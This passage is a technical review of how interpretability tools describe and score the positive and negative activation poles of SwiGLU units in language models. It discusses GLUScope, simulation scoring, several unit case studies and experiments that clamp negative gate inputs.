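In a test on both poles, the accurate description would score higher than the vague one under the first two rules, but lower if the tool drops the signs. A tool that uses absolute values in both selection and scoring would therefore produce vague descriptions and give them high scores.

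Choi and colleagues added the five random excerpts to penalise broad descriptions. The excerpts can catch a description that applies to much ordinary text, but they are much less likely to catch one that is wrong only about the opposite pole, because five short random excerpts will rarely contain anything close to that pole.

EleutherAI, an AI research group, made a more general criticism of simulation scoring when it released its own description library in July 2024. Its example was a feature that activates on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". If the description mentions only "stop", the simulator can mark every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation. EleutherAI also called randomly chosen counterexamples a weak test of precision, and it experimented with taking them from features whose directions in the model are similar to that of the feature being described.

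The opposite pole of a SwiGLU unit is an obvious source of such counterexamples, because it often shares the gate's condition with the pole under test and its exemplars already exist in Transluce's pipeline. The extra computation would be small. Choi and colleagues estimate that scoring the best descriptions for the whole model on another set of 25 excerpts would take 116 GPU hours, so 20 excerpts from the opposite pole would take about 93. At the rate they paid for simulation, that would cost less than $200.

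Without this test, the scores do little to favor pole-specific descriptions. The method uses these scores to select the published description from 25 candidates, and it also used them to choose the explainer's training examples during distillation. Many descriptions may still be specific to one pole, because the explainer receives exemplars from only that pole and details that help the simulator locate the right tokens raise a description's score, but the published scores don't show how many are.

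In steering, a user changes a model's behaviour by setting the activations of selected units. In pilot experiments with their own interface, Choi and colleagues found that steering benefits from descriptions that also predict where a unit is not relevant. They also found that some units with descriptions about the Bible were active on unrelated text. They recommend a scoring method that measures precision.

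### Why the average scores do not separate the poles

The main results are averages over both poles, except for the comparison with the human expert, which used one pole per unit. Choi and colleagues do not report separate means for positive and negative poles.

Averaging scores separately for positive and negative poles would reveal less than it seems to, because chance decides which pole of a unit is positive. Even if most units have one readable pole and one unreadable pole, the two averages should be about the same over hundreds of thousands of units.

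Comparing the scores of the stronger and weaker pole of the same unit would be more useful than an overall mean. A mean of 0.6 could come from every unit scoring 0.6 on both poles, or from every unit scoring 0.9 on one and 0.3 on the other. If a unit rarely reaches one pole, the 20 most extreme excerpts for that pole may include fairly weak activations with little in common, and the pole's description would then probably score low.

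The distribution of scores within layers leaves the same question open. In layers 14 to 18 and in layers 30 and 31, the scores have two peaks. Some units may be easy to describe at both poles and others hard at both, or many units may have one easy pole and one hard pole. The published histograms combine the poles, so they would look the same in either case. Comparing each unit's two scores would distinguish between these possibilities.

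The scores also cover only the strongest activations at each pole. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that units that strongly influence a model's behaviour sometimes have activations outside the range they described. They suggest extending the method to weaker activations. EleutherAI's experiments with SAE features support this suggestion, because descriptions based only on the highest activations were too narrow and performed worse across the full range than descriptions based on examples of all strengths.

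Extending the range to weaker examples is more complicated for a SwiGLU unit than for an SAE feature, because a mildly negative activation can come from either of two sign combinations of the gate and up projections, and the inputs that produce one may have nothing in common with those that produce the other. A tool that collected weaker examples by the sign of the activation alone would mix the two groups, just as a tool that uses absolute values mixes positive and negative activations.

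### What other tools do with the sign

Many other tools come from work on models or features that have no large negative values. Gerstner and Schütze review several in their GLUScope paper, including OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, which focuses on GPT-2 small. It shows excerpts from different ranges of a neuron's activations, such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50%, along with explanations by GPT-4. In GPT-2 the bottom half contains no large values, but in a SwiGLU unit it could contain everything from weak activations to the most negative ones, and a random sample would rarely include the extremes.

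Neuronpedia, a large website for exploring the internal features of language models, mainly those of SAEs, offers several automatic explainers. Its *np_max-act-logits* explainer gives the describing model 24 tokens of text around the maximum activation, the token with that maximum, and the top ten tokens by logit. Its *np_acts-logits-general* explainer, which has fewer instructions and suits more capable models, also shows 24 tokens around the maximum. Choosing text around the maximum is reasonable for a feature that is never negative, but these settings would completely leave out the negative pole of a SwiGLU unit if used unchanged.

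EleutherAI's library tests descriptions with two methods that need less compute than simulation. In detection, a language model uses a description to predict which of several excerpts activate the feature. The excerpts include activating ones from each tenth of the activation range and 20 random ones that don't activate the feature. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the model predicts whether the marks are in the right places. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* score uses the same idea, with examples from different parts of the activation range.

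Both tests require dividing text into activating and non-activating excerpts. This is simple for an SAE feature, which is exactly zero on most tokens. A SwiGLU unit's activation is almost never exactly zero, so the user has to choose a threshold. If the threshold applies to the absolute value, excerpts from both poles count as activating, and "words about food" would be a good description. If it applies to the signed value, the opposite pole counts as non-activating. A test could then use that pole's exemplars as difficult counterexamples, but random sampling would rarely pick them. EleutherAI's account of the library covers SAE features and gives no rule for signed activations.

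A user can adapt most of these tools to negative activations by running them a second time with every activation multiplied by −1. If the tool also shows the explainer which tokens the unit promotes, the second run has to list the tokens that negative activations promote. Otherwise the explainer would see text on which the unit is negative alongside the tokens it promotes when positive.

This mistake could be serious for units whose inputs are hard to interpret. EleutherAI describes an SAE feature that activates on many different function words and punctuation marks. The model writing the description found no pattern in these tokens. After it received a list of tokens that the feature promotes, including "her", "she" and "herself", it revised the description to mention female pronouns. If the feature had been the negative pole of a SwiGLU unit, and the list had shown the tokens that a positive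 activation promotes, the revised description would have said that negative activations promote these pronouns when they suppress them.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* starts from a unit's weights instead of exemplars. Its method, ROTATE, searches for directions close to the unit's weight vector that align strongly with a small group of tokens. A language model describes each direction, and the method combines these descriptions into one for the whole unit. In direct comparisons on units from two models, the combined descriptions won two to three times as often as descriptions based on activating text, including some from the method of Choi and colleagues.

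On the input side, the paper's experiments apply ROTATE to w_gate because the gating activation is mostly positive, which simplifies the analysis. According to the paper, the method would work equally well on w_in. Since both poles need an open gate, a description of w_gate covers what they have in common, such as "words about food". The information that distinguishes them is in w_in.

The test of these input descriptions also favours the positive pole. For each direction, a language model writes 40 texts that match the description and 40 that do not. The description passes if the unit's maximum activation is significantly higher, on average, for the matching texts. A text that opens the gate and makes the value strongly negative produces a large negative activation, which does not raise the maximum. A correct description of what opens the gate could therefore fail for a unit that is usually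 negative. ROTATE's descriptions passed for 71% of directions in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 58% in layer 22, compared with at most 49% and 46% for the SAE-based alternatives. Some of the failures may have come from responses at the negative pole. The paper does take some account of sign, since one of its prompts splits the material by polarity.

Simulation scoring is still in use. In December 2025, Transluce published a second simulator for descriptions of features in Llama-3.1-8B. Its model card on Hugging Face describes the same kind of score, a correlation between simulated and true activations.

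A tool from August 2026 describes the two poles of hidden units separately. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a language model to group the components that contributed to a particular prediction by similar meaning. They mostly work with the features of transcoders, which are learned replacements for feed-forward layers and resemble SAEs. For each feature, the describing model receives five excerpts from Neuronpedia that activate it, along with lists of the tokens it most promotes and most suppresses.

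Patel and colleagues also applied their method to the original hidden units of Gemma-2-2B, using circuits built with *ADAG* (2026), another automated tool for analysing groups of units. Neuronpedia does not host descriptions of these units, so they produced their own. They describe a unit's positive and negative activations separately, and in each circuit they use the description that matches the sign of the unit's activation on the prompt. If the invented food unit had an activation of −12 on a prompt, it would get the label about the future tense, even if its positive activations were larger or more common in other text.

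## Do both poles carry meanings that people can read?

Some SwiGLU units have two readable poles, but in most of the units studied closely, one pole has an obvious meaning and the other is weak and hard to interpret. Researchers have studied only a few units in this detail and picked nearly all of them because they looked interesting or easy to read, so these cases show which arrangements exist but not how common each one is.

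### Contrasting and related poles

One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a clear example of two readable poles. Choi and colleagues collected separate exemplars for the two poles of every unit in the model. They label this one "West/East coast" and show four of its most negative excerpts and three of its most positive.

All four negative excerpts concern the same part of the United States: a trip to Portland, new homes in Kent, Washington, salmon fishing in Puget Sound, and a view of the Strait of Juan de Fuca. None mentions California, so "Pacific Northwest" would describe them better than "West Coast".

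The positive excerpts are less consistent. One is a question about ski routes in the "eastern sierra", which is in California, so only the word "eastern" connects it to the East Coast. Another lists beers from the east coast, the west coast and Colorado. The third is a countdown to a premiere, with a timestamp that includes "-0500", the offset of US Eastern Standard Time. Someone who saw only these three might guess "east, in various senses". A tool that used only the highest activations would therefore have found the less clear of this unit's two poles.

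Choi and colleagues write that the patterns at the two poles are "often related", but they don't give a count, and they chose this unit to illustrate an interesting relationship. The arithmetic alone also makes some similarity likely, because activations at both poles require an open gate.

Unit 3,327 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B may have a similar structure. Gerstner and Schütze looked up the tokens closest to its weight vectors and found that the gate responds mostly to city names, above all *Paris*. The value is negative for countries and cities in continental Europe, and positive for things connected with the former British Empire. A negative activation promotes pieces of French place names, especially rivers such as the Seine and the Marne. The weights therefore suggest a contrast between two groups of places, with cities as the common theme. Gerstner and Schütze do not list the tokens that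 a positive activation promotes, so its effect remains unknown.

In other units, the two poles have related topics. Unit 8,607 in layer 25, the city unit from the discussion of double checking, seems to promote cities at one pole and villages or national governments at the other. Villages and national governments are alternatives to cities, but they do not form a scale with cities at one end.

Unit 5,372 in layer 30 is harder to interpret. Its gate responds to *institute*. Its value is positive for *wildlife* and similar words and negative for *institute*, and its output vector promotes *natural* and suppresses tokens that begin with "inst". On the word "Massachusetts", the unit promotes *Institute*. Judging by the weights, this should be a negative activation, with an open gate and a negative value, so that subtracting the output vector makes *Institute* more likely. The negative pole plausibly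 helps complete "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", but it is less obvious why the same unit should promote *natural* at the positive pole.

Gerstner and Schütze call most of these additional analyses "quick and dirty". They relied mainly on token lists and noticed the units for unsystematic reasons, such as a strong activation on a particular name.

### Poles with no obvious connection

The best example of unrelated poles is a unit from *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, though even its poles may be related. The unit is most positive on program code full of comparison and negation operators and most negative on a sentence with "until 1817". Code and historical dates have little in common, but the sentence is about something that did not happen until 1817, so negation could connect the two poles. "Until" also sets a limit, much as a comparison operator does in code.

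This unit shows how much the sorting depends on the level of description. If the description is abstract enough, a reader can connect almost any two sets of excerpts, so the claim that the poles are often related needs a comparison with chance. One could show a judge the description of a unit's positive pole and five descriptions of negative poles from the same layer, then ask which of the five belongs to the same unit. A judge who guessed at random would be right 20% of the time. Choi and colleagues have already published the descriptions needed for this test, covering both poles of every unit in the Llama model.

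The paper uses a test of this form for a different purpose. It calls the directions that ROTATE finds in a unit's gate vector "vocabulary channels". A language model had to match strongly activating texts to the right channel description out of five, and it chose correctly for 49% to 60% of the texts, depending on the model and layer. An existing kind of experiment could therefore measure how often the two poles are related.

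### Units with one readable pole

The main case studies by Gerstner and Schütze are more detailed, because they combine the weights with each unit's most extreme activations in 20 million tokens of OLMo-7B's training data. The table covers five of their six units. Each excerpt ends at the token with the extreme activation, and the word shown after it is the next word in the training text.

| Unit (layer.number) | Effect of a positive activation | Text at the stronger pole | Text at the weaker pole |
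|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | promotes *review* | the end of an e-book description, then "Reviews" | "at the bottom of this", then "post" |
| 28.9766 | promotes *well* | "Oh", then ", well" | "Seek to understand them more", then "fully" |
| 29.10900 | promotes *these* | "at the drop of a hat", then a full stop | "la couleur de sa robe et", then "le" |
| 29.4180 | promotes *there* | "here or", then "there" | "issued or paid there", then "for" |
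| 30.10972 | suppresses *when* | "puts you on multiple webpages at", then "as soon as" | "the rest of the new year", then "You" |

The first four units are far stronger at the positive pole than at the negative one. Gerstner and Schütze observe that many of their units have one much larger pole, which is often also easier to interpret. In such cases they describe only that pole and put the other in an appendix table.

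The stronger poles make sense given the weights. In the *review* unit, both w_gate and w_in point roughly in the same direction as w_out, with cosines of 0.50 and 0.71. If the stream already points towards *review*, the unit adds more of it. The *well* unit works much the same way, with cosines of 0.41 and 0.60.

The *these* unit promotes *these*, probably as the start of "these days", when a combination of conditions holds. Its gate responds to words like *today* and *nowadays*, and both the gate and the value also require that *these* is not already the prediction. The unit activates most strongly on an excerpt about social media tools that "come and go at the drop of a hat". A full stop follows in the text, but "these days" would have been a natural continuation.

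The weaker poles are much less clear, though one can invent explanations for some of them. After "understand them more", an adverb is likely but *well* would be wrong, so subtracting *well* would help. After "issued or paid there", a second *there* would be wrong too. "At the bottom of this" could easily continue with *review*, but the correct word was *post*. Gerstner and Schütze do not propose these explanations, and each rests on a single excerpt. The weaker pole of the *these* unit is even harder to explain, because its excerpt has no evident connection with *these*. The excerpt is one of the few French sentences in a training set that was meant to contain only English and program code.

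These weak activations more likely came from an open gate with a negative value than from a slightly negative gate input. The latter would have required a value two to three times as large as the one that would give the unit's positive peak if g and u were equal. The appendix table lists only the activations, which is not enough to confirm this.

The *when* unit, 30.10972, is the only one of the five whose stronger pole is negative. It clearly promotes *when* at that pole and suppresses it at the positive one, although the text at the positive pole, a sentence about the new year, does not obviously illustrate the suppression.

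The unit's strongest excerpt contains "at as soon as", which isn't normal English. Gerstner and Schütze found what looks like another version of the same text with the words "at when". They suspect that software produced both by paraphrasing a sentence that contained "at once", replacing *once* with a synonym that fits only in other contexts. Many of the unit's most negative activations are on "at" where one would expect "at once". The model may have learned to predict *when* there because its training data included such faulty paraphrases. A person given only these excerpts might describe the pole as "at once", and would need the weights to find out that the unit promotes *when*.

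### How the selection favours one pole

Gerstner and Schütze took their case studies only from prediction and suppression units, which make up about 0.5% of OLMo-7B's units. For most classes in their survey, they chose the unit whose output vector had the most extreme outliers among the tokens. All the chosen units are in the last four of the model's 32 layers, where such units are most common.

This selection probably makes one-sided units look more typical than they are. In a prediction or suppression unit, the tokens that stand out are mostly at one end of the output vector. A unit that promotes one set of tokens at its positive pole and another at its negative pole would more likely be a "partition" unit, whose output vector separates two groups of tokens. Gerstner and Schütze set their cutoffs so that no prediction or suppression unit is also a partition unit, which means none of the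 main case studies could be one. The 1,000 partition units under their definition would be a good place to look for two readable poles.

The unequal sizes of the poles may not be typical either. In the Gemma unit that Shabalin and Piotrowski plot, large positive and large negative activations are about equally common. This shows that both poles can be strong, but Shabalin and Piotrowski do not say what kinds of text produce these activations, so we cannot tell whether both poles are readable.

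Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that their case studies could be criticized as cherry-picked. They warn that the interpretations may not hold in earlier layers or for polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things.

### Three interpretations of a two-poled unit

A unit's two poles could represent one signed contrast, two separate features, or a real feature at one pole and a residue at the other. The table lists the expected findings in each case.

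| Interpretation | Exemplars | Weights | Effect of removing one pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signed contrast | Same theme, opposite values | Both ends of w_in are readable and belong to one theme | Removing either pole loses part of the same distinction |
| Two features | Both sets are coherent but have different themes | Both ends of w_in and w_out are readable and unrelated | Predictions get worse on two unrelated kinds of text |
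| One feature and a residue | One set is coherent, the other weak and mixed | Only one end is readable | Removing the weak pole changes little |

SwiGLU's arithmetic most naturally fits a signed contrast, in which the gate selects a topic and the value measures where the input lies on a scale within that topic. The unit then adds or subtracts its output vector in proportion to the value. Later layers can recover the position on the scale from a single direction in the residual stream, and both signs carry information.

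The coast unit's exemplars fit this interpretation well, but exemplars from the two extremes cannot show that there is a continuous scale between them. The interpretation could be tested further. If the gate responds to American regions and the value runs from west to east, text about Chicago should open the gate but have a value near zero, while text about cooking should leave the gate closed. Both would give an activation near zero, and only measuring g could distinguish them.

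One argument for two separate features is that a model probably needs to represent far more concepts than it has units. A SwiGLU unit has two directions at right angles that produce large activations, so it could represent two concepts if they rarely occur together.

A single gate can open for several independent reasons. In experiments with vocabulary channels, when the researchers removed from the gate vector the channel that best matched a text, the unit's activation on that text fell towards zero, but removing a different channel hardly changed it. Both poles need the gate to be open, but they could still have quite different topics if some of these reasons usually coincide with a positive value and others with a negative one. The researchers did not test this, because they described both poles with the same gate channels and varied only the channels from w_in.

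The output vector is a more serious constraint, because the unit writes the same vector for both features, with opposite signs. This is useful only if the model benefits from adding the vector in one context and subtracting it in the other, or if other units cancel the unwanted part. The "until" unit's exemplars fit the two-feature interpretation, and the *Institute* unit has readable tokens at both ends of its weights, but neither case includes a test of whether the model uses both poles.

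On the third interpretation, the weaker pole is a side effect. Training improves a unit only to the extent that its activations affect the predictions, so if one pole is useful and the other is rarely active, training does little to give the other a consistent meaning. A ReLU would set the weaker pole's activations to zero, but SwiGLU does not. The stream has fewer dimensions than the model has concepts, so many directions overlap slightly. Unrelated text can therefore produce a stream vector with a component that points against w_in, which makes the value negative by accident.

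The *review*, *well*, *these* and *there* units fit this account best. Their second pole is weak, and its excerpts have no clear theme. In the *there* unit, even the tokens at the negative end of w_in are unreadable because they are unknown Unicode characters. But these units were also more likely to be selected because they have clear output tokens at one end.

The residue interpretation is easy to accept too quickly, because any failure to find a pattern seems to support it. A pole's meaning could depend on the structure of a long passage and not appear in a short excerpt. A weak pole may also matter more than its size suggests. At an activation of −3.66, the *well* unit subtracts about a fifth as much of its output vector as it adds at its positive peak, which could be enough to change the ranking of two tokens with similar probabilities.

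The *when* unit resembles both a contrast and a residue. Its poles push the same token in opposite directions, as in a contrast, but one pole is less than half as strong as the other, and the weaker pole's only published excerpt is hard to connect with the unit's role. Classifying a unit by its exemplars, by its weights and by its effects can give three different results.

### A readable pole with no effect

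Readable exemplars are not sufficient evidence, as a case from a model without gated units shows. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studies models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, which leaves each unit with few connections to explain. One of its examples is unit 2,461 in layer 1 of a small model trained on simple stories. The unit uses GELU, and the paper examines the unit's input before GELU is applied.

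The unit responds to verbs of speech such as "announced", "whispered" and "said" at its positive end, where activations are between 3.5 and 3.9. The most common words at its negative end, between −7.2 and −6.4, are "is" and "are". Both ends are easy to read, and one could describe the unit as a contrast between speaking and being.

GELU removes almost all of the negative end. An input of 3.5 gives an output of about 3.5, but an input of −6.4 or below gives an output within one billionth of zero. The unit's average input of −2.0 gives about −0.05, so the unit writes even less to the stream on "is" and "are" than on an average word. Later layers cannot use this unit to recognise "is", because many other inputs also give an output of almost zero.

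The label "is and are" may not describe what causes the negative response. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set individual input weights to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. For seven of the 20 weights they analysed, the changes were mainly at commas and full stops. The researchers attribute much of the negative response to these seven weights, since "is" and "are" in the stories often come a word or two after punctuation.

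Three of the weights that push the unit down respond to words such as "thought", "believed" and "understood", which resemble verbs of speech and might otherwise activate the unit. These weights keep it inactive by pushing its input below zero. Once the unit is inactive, pushing the input further, from −3 to −7, makes almost no difference.

A SwiGLU unit does not set its negative values to zero, so a negative activation always changes the residual stream. The change might still have no effect on the predictions, for example if another unit cancels it or if no later component responds to that direction. To find out, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the model's output changes.

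In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) identified the units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributed most to the answer when the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and 13 of these were active at their negative pole. One is unit 8,079 in layer 23, whose negative pole has a description about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. By rescaling only this unit's activation, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions.

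This is good evidence that a negative pole can be readable and affect the model's answers. It does not show that the positive pole of the same unit also has a meaning, because the experiment rescaled the activation only on questions where it was negative. Testing both poles would require repeating the intervention on texts where the same unit is strongly positive.

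## What is missed if only the largest positive and negative values are examined?

A list of a SwiGLU unit's largest positive and negative activations leaves out almost every case where the gate input g is negative. These cases are very common, and in one unit of OLMo-7B they include the contexts that are easiest to interpret. Trained models also depend on them. When researchers set the negative gate inputs of 1% of units to zero, two of three models lost most of their ability to recognise grammatical sentences in one of two tests.

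### Why the lists omit negative gate inputs

Positive and negative activations each come from two of the four sign combinations of the gate input g and the value u, one with a positive g and one with a negative g. When g is negative, the activation's magnitude can't exceed 0.278 times that of u. If the 20 strongest excerpts for one sign all have activations above 8 in magnitude, an input with a negative g would need a u of magnitude about 29 or more to join them.

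In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) examined ten gated models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that 62% to 83% of gate inputs in the middle layers were zero or negative, depending on the model. Some gate inputs are so negative that the unit writes almost nothing. But a gate input g can have an effect without being exactly at SiLU's minimum, since SiLU(g) is at least half as deep as that minimum for any g between about −3 and −0.33.

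### GLUScope

Gerstner and Schütze released GLUScope in February 2026 to show all four sign combinations of a unit. They ran OLMo-7B-0424, the model from their case studies, on a random sample of Dolma, the model's public training data. The sample contains just over 20 million tokens in 45,734 texts, each cut off after 1,024 tokens. The run took about five days on a single GPU.

The resulting dataset gives the frequency of each sign combination for every unit. For each combination, it also records the average and the 16 most extreme values of g, SiLU(g), u and the activation a, along with the texts where the extremes occurred. A text can appear only once in each list, so one repetitive document can't fill it.

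The lists for g and SiLU(g) contain different inputs when g is negative, so both are useful. At the most negative values of g, the gate is shut and the unit is almost inactive. SiLU(g) is most negative near g = −1.28, where a negative gate input has the most influence.

The GLUScope website shows only a few selected units, since nobody could look through all 352,256. Users can generate a page for any other unit in about a minute without running the model again.

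GLUScope's 16 examples are still the most extreme ones within their sign combination. They cover every combination, but they don't show what a unit does on an ordinary token. The frequencies and averages give some indication of that.

### Unit 31.9634

Gerstner and Schütze demonstrate GLUScope on unit 31.9634, in the last layer of OLMo-7B. With the signs GLUScope uses, the unit's output vector w_out points towards *again* and a few similar tokens, while w_gate and w_in both point away from *again*. A positive activation therefore promotes *again* and a negative one suppresses it.

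| g | u | Share of activations | Most extreme a | Effect on *again* | Typical contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | see below | 3.48 | promotes | no clear pattern |
| positive | negative | 67.7% | −5.12 | suppresses | before "meanwhile", "instead", "later" |
| negative | negative | 17.34% | 1.58 | promotes | before "again", or where "again" would fit |
| negative | positive | see below | small, negative | suppresses | no clear pattern |

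The two combinations without a figure share the remaining 15%.

This unit is puzzling if we look only at its largest positive activations. The largest is on "door", where the next word is "often", and the second largest is on the end of "volcanoes", where the next word is "body". Neither has an obvious connection with *again*. The largest negative activations have a pattern, since the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", but the connection with *again* is still not obvious.

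The contexts in which g and u are both negative explain the output vector. Many of these activations occur on the word "once", as in "once again". Gerstner and Schütze explain that *again* is already a likely next token in these contexts, so the residual stream points slightly towards it. Since w_gate points away from *again*, g is slightly negative, and so is SiLU(g). The value u is negative for the same reason. The product of SiLU(g) and u is therefore positive, and the unit makes *again* even more likely.

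This works only if the gate input g is mildly negative. If the stream pointed very strongly towards *again*, g might fall to −6 and the unit would add almost nothing. The value u must also be much more negative than g. If g and u were equal and negative, the activation could not exceed 0.48. To reach 1.58, u must be −5.7 or lower.

Gerstner and Schütze point out that an older tool would have missed these contexts because 1.58 is much smaller than the extremes. But 1.58 is 45% of the unit's largest positive activation, so on "once" the unit can add nearly half as much of its output vector as it ever adds. The unit is in the last layer, so no later layer can cancel this addition, though other units in the same layer could.

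Activations with g and u both negative make up 17.34% of this unit's total, while those with both positive make up at most 15%. More than half of the unit's positive activations therefore come from the both-negative combination, which a list of its largest positive values would leave out.

The evidence is still limited because it comes from a single example. Gerstner and Schütze judged the contexts by reading them and did not test whether removing the small activations made the model worse at predicting *again*.

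### The same unit with opposite signs

Gerstner and Schütze (2025) report the opposite signs for unit 31.9634. In their paper, the activation is +5.12 before "Meanwhile" and −3.48 on "door", and the "once" contexts appear among the weaker negative activations instead of the positive ones.

Reversing both w_in and w_out, which leaves a unit's behaviour unchanged, explains all of these differences, including the angles. In the 2025 paper, the cosine is −0.72 between w_gate and w_in, 0.72 between w_gate and w_out, and −0.85 between w_in and w_out. The reversal changes the sign of the first two and preserves the third, so the reading vectors, w_gate and w_in, point in similar directions and w_out points the opposite way, as the GLUScope paper describes.

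The change probably comes from a step that prepares the weights before the analysis. The GLUScope paper takes this step from separate work by Gerstner and Schütze on "weakening neurons", without describing it in detail. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) describes the weight comparison in the later version of that work as having "the gate's sign gauged away", which suggests that the comparison removes the arbitrary choice of sign.

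A natural rule would be to reverse w_in and w_out whenever the cosine between w_gate and w_in is negative. This would explain the reversal of 31.9634, but one unit is weak evidence, and the other case studies provide an easy test. The *when* unit, 30.10972, has a cosine of −0.45 in the 2025 paper and extremes of 2.67 and −6.14. If the rule holds, those extremes should appear in the GLUScope data as −2.67 and 6.14, while the *review* unit should keep its signs because its cosine is positive.

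Mixing the two sign conventions leads to a wrong conclusion about what the unit does. Suppose a researcher takes the activation of −5.12 before "Meanwhile" from GLUScope and multiplies it by the 2025 version of w_out, which points away from *again*. The result points towards *again*, so the unit seems to promote the word in contexts where it actually suppresses it. A dataset of signed activations therefore needs to come with either a description of its sign convention or the matching output vectors.

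The suggested rule would give most units a definite sign, but the sign would not always be stable. The *there* unit has a cosine of −0.03 between its reading vectors. A little more training could move the cosine to +0.03, and the rule would then swap the names of the unit's poles even though the unit had hardly changed.

### What the angle predicts for this unit

Under GLUScope's convention, the cosine between w_gate and w_in is 0.72, an angle of about 44 degrees. Gerstner and Schütze expected g and u to usually have the same sign, which would make most activations positive. The earlier comparison of extremes showed that the pole that should be about six times stronger is the weaker one.

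If inputs pointed in all directions equally often, g and u would have the same sign on 75% of tokens, and g would be positive with u negative on only 12%. In the measurements, g and u have the same sign on at most 32% of tokens, and g is positive with u negative on 67.7%.

The two combinations with a negative u together account for at least 85% of tokens, whereas u would be negative on half of them if the inputs had no preferred direction. If u followed a normal distribution, its mean would be about one standard deviation below zero. The gate input is positive on at least 67.7% of tokens. A component shared by all inputs, like the one Tuomi found to keep most gates closed, could explain both shifts. In this unit, it would instead tend to keep the gate open and u negative.

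On a typical token, then, this unit subtracts a little of *again*. This would be a sensible default, since *again* is rarely the next word. When *again* is likely, the gate input drops below zero and the unit adds it. This interpretation, which Gerstner and Schütze do not propose, fits the frequencies and connects the "once" contexts with the "meanwhile" contexts. If it is right, "before words like meanwhile" describes only the strongest cases of something the unit does on two thirds of all tokens.

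### Removing negative gate inputs

Kong and colleagues (ICLR 2026) removed negative gate inputs to test whether models use them. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base, which all use SwiGLU, and several Pythia models, which use GELU without a second factor.

They concentrated on a small group of units they call Wasserstein neurons. To find them, they ran each model on Wikipedia text, collected each unit's gate inputs, and rescaled these to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between each unit's distribution and a normal distribution, which is the average distance the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The units with the largest distances are the Wasserstein neurons.

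An earlier study had found that units with a high Wasserstein distance map similar inputs to very different outputs. Kong and colleagues measured this property directly by taking random pairs of inputs and dividing the distance between a unit's two outputs by the distance between the inputs. In Llama, the top 1% of units by this measure overlapped heavily with the top 1% by Wasserstein distance. Choosing units by either measure gave the same overall result.

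The intervention replaces g with max(g, 0) in the selected units, so negative gate inputs become zero and positive ones stay the same. Kong and colleagues usually applied it to the top 1% of units in each layer, which is about 143 out of 14,336 in Llama. They compared it with two controls:

- They clamped the same number of randomly chosen units, and repeated this ten times.
- They clamped the units with the smallest Wasserstein distances, increasing their number until the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, rose as much as with the top 1%.

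The second control is important because any serious damage to a model could make its grammar worse. Matching the perplexity let Kong and colleagues test whether the Wasserstein neurons matter for grammar in particular.

Clamping 2% of the units doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral, and clamping 5% doubled that of Qwen. Clamping random units had much less effect. To match the effect of the top 1%, Kong and colleagues had to clamp the 20% to 50% of units with the smallest distances.

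They measured grammar with two collections of sentence pairs, BLiMP and TSE. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one. The model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs covering many kinds of grammar. TSE has about 350,000 pairs, which test subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that usually need a negation.

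The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last column is the average over eight other benchmarks, which mostly cover science questions, common sense and reading comprehension.

| Model | Clamped units | BLiMP | TSE | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | top 1% | −3.7 | −29.2 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | bottom 40% | +0.3 | +1.5 | −10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | top 1% | −5.4 | −30.0 | −1.0 |
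| Mistral 7B | bottom 50% | −0.5 | +2.6 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | top 1% | −1.9 | −6.2 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | bottom 20% | −1.2 | −2.4 | −1.7 |

Clamping random units changed BLiMP and TSE by at most 0.3 points.

In Llama and Mistral, clamping the Wasserstein neurons reduces TSE accuracy to about 55%, not far above guessing, but does limited damage on other benchmarks. Clamping the bottom units, the control, leaves grammar intact but does more damage on the other benchmarks. For Llama, Kong and colleagues put the added error on those benchmarks at about 4% for the Wasserstein neurons and 11% for the control. They call this pattern a double dissociation between grammar and other abilities.

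The result is much weaker on BLiMP, where the largest drop is 5.4 points. It is also weaker in Qwen, where the Wasserstein neurons matter slightly more than the control on the other benchmarks too, so the effects are not opposite there. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen is less selective but point out that grammar still declines more than the other abilities.

In further tests on Llama, clamping the Wasserstein neurons made determiners, punctuation and auxiliary verbs harder to predict compared with the control, but not nouns or main verbs. The early layers were the most sensitive. Clamping only the first four layers raised the error on words like "ever" by 20 points.

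### Does the sign of the small values matter?

Zeroing negative gate inputs removes both their size and their sign. In an appendix, Kong and colleagues changed the activation function of the Wasserstein neurons in three other ways to separate these effects.

Replacing SiLU(g) with g for positive gate inputs made very little difference, so the slight curve on SiLU's positive side is unimportant. Setting SiLU(g) to zero did more harm for positive gate inputs than for negative ones, as expected, since the large activations come from open gates. Reversing the sign of SiLU(g) wherever g was negative did the most harm, raising the perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277 when applied to 2% of the units.

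Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign itself carries essential information. However, reversing the sign moves each affected output twice as far as zeroing does (−0.2 becomes +0.2 instead of 0), so some of the additional harm would occur even if the sign itself did not matter. The larger change is unlikely to account for all of the additional harm, because zeroing 2% of the units only doubled the perplexity in Llama and Mistral, while the reversal multiplied it by 350. A fairer comparison would reverse the sign and halve the size, which changes most of the outputs by 1.5 times as much as zeroing, or would add random changes of the same size as the reversal.

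### What the clamp does not test

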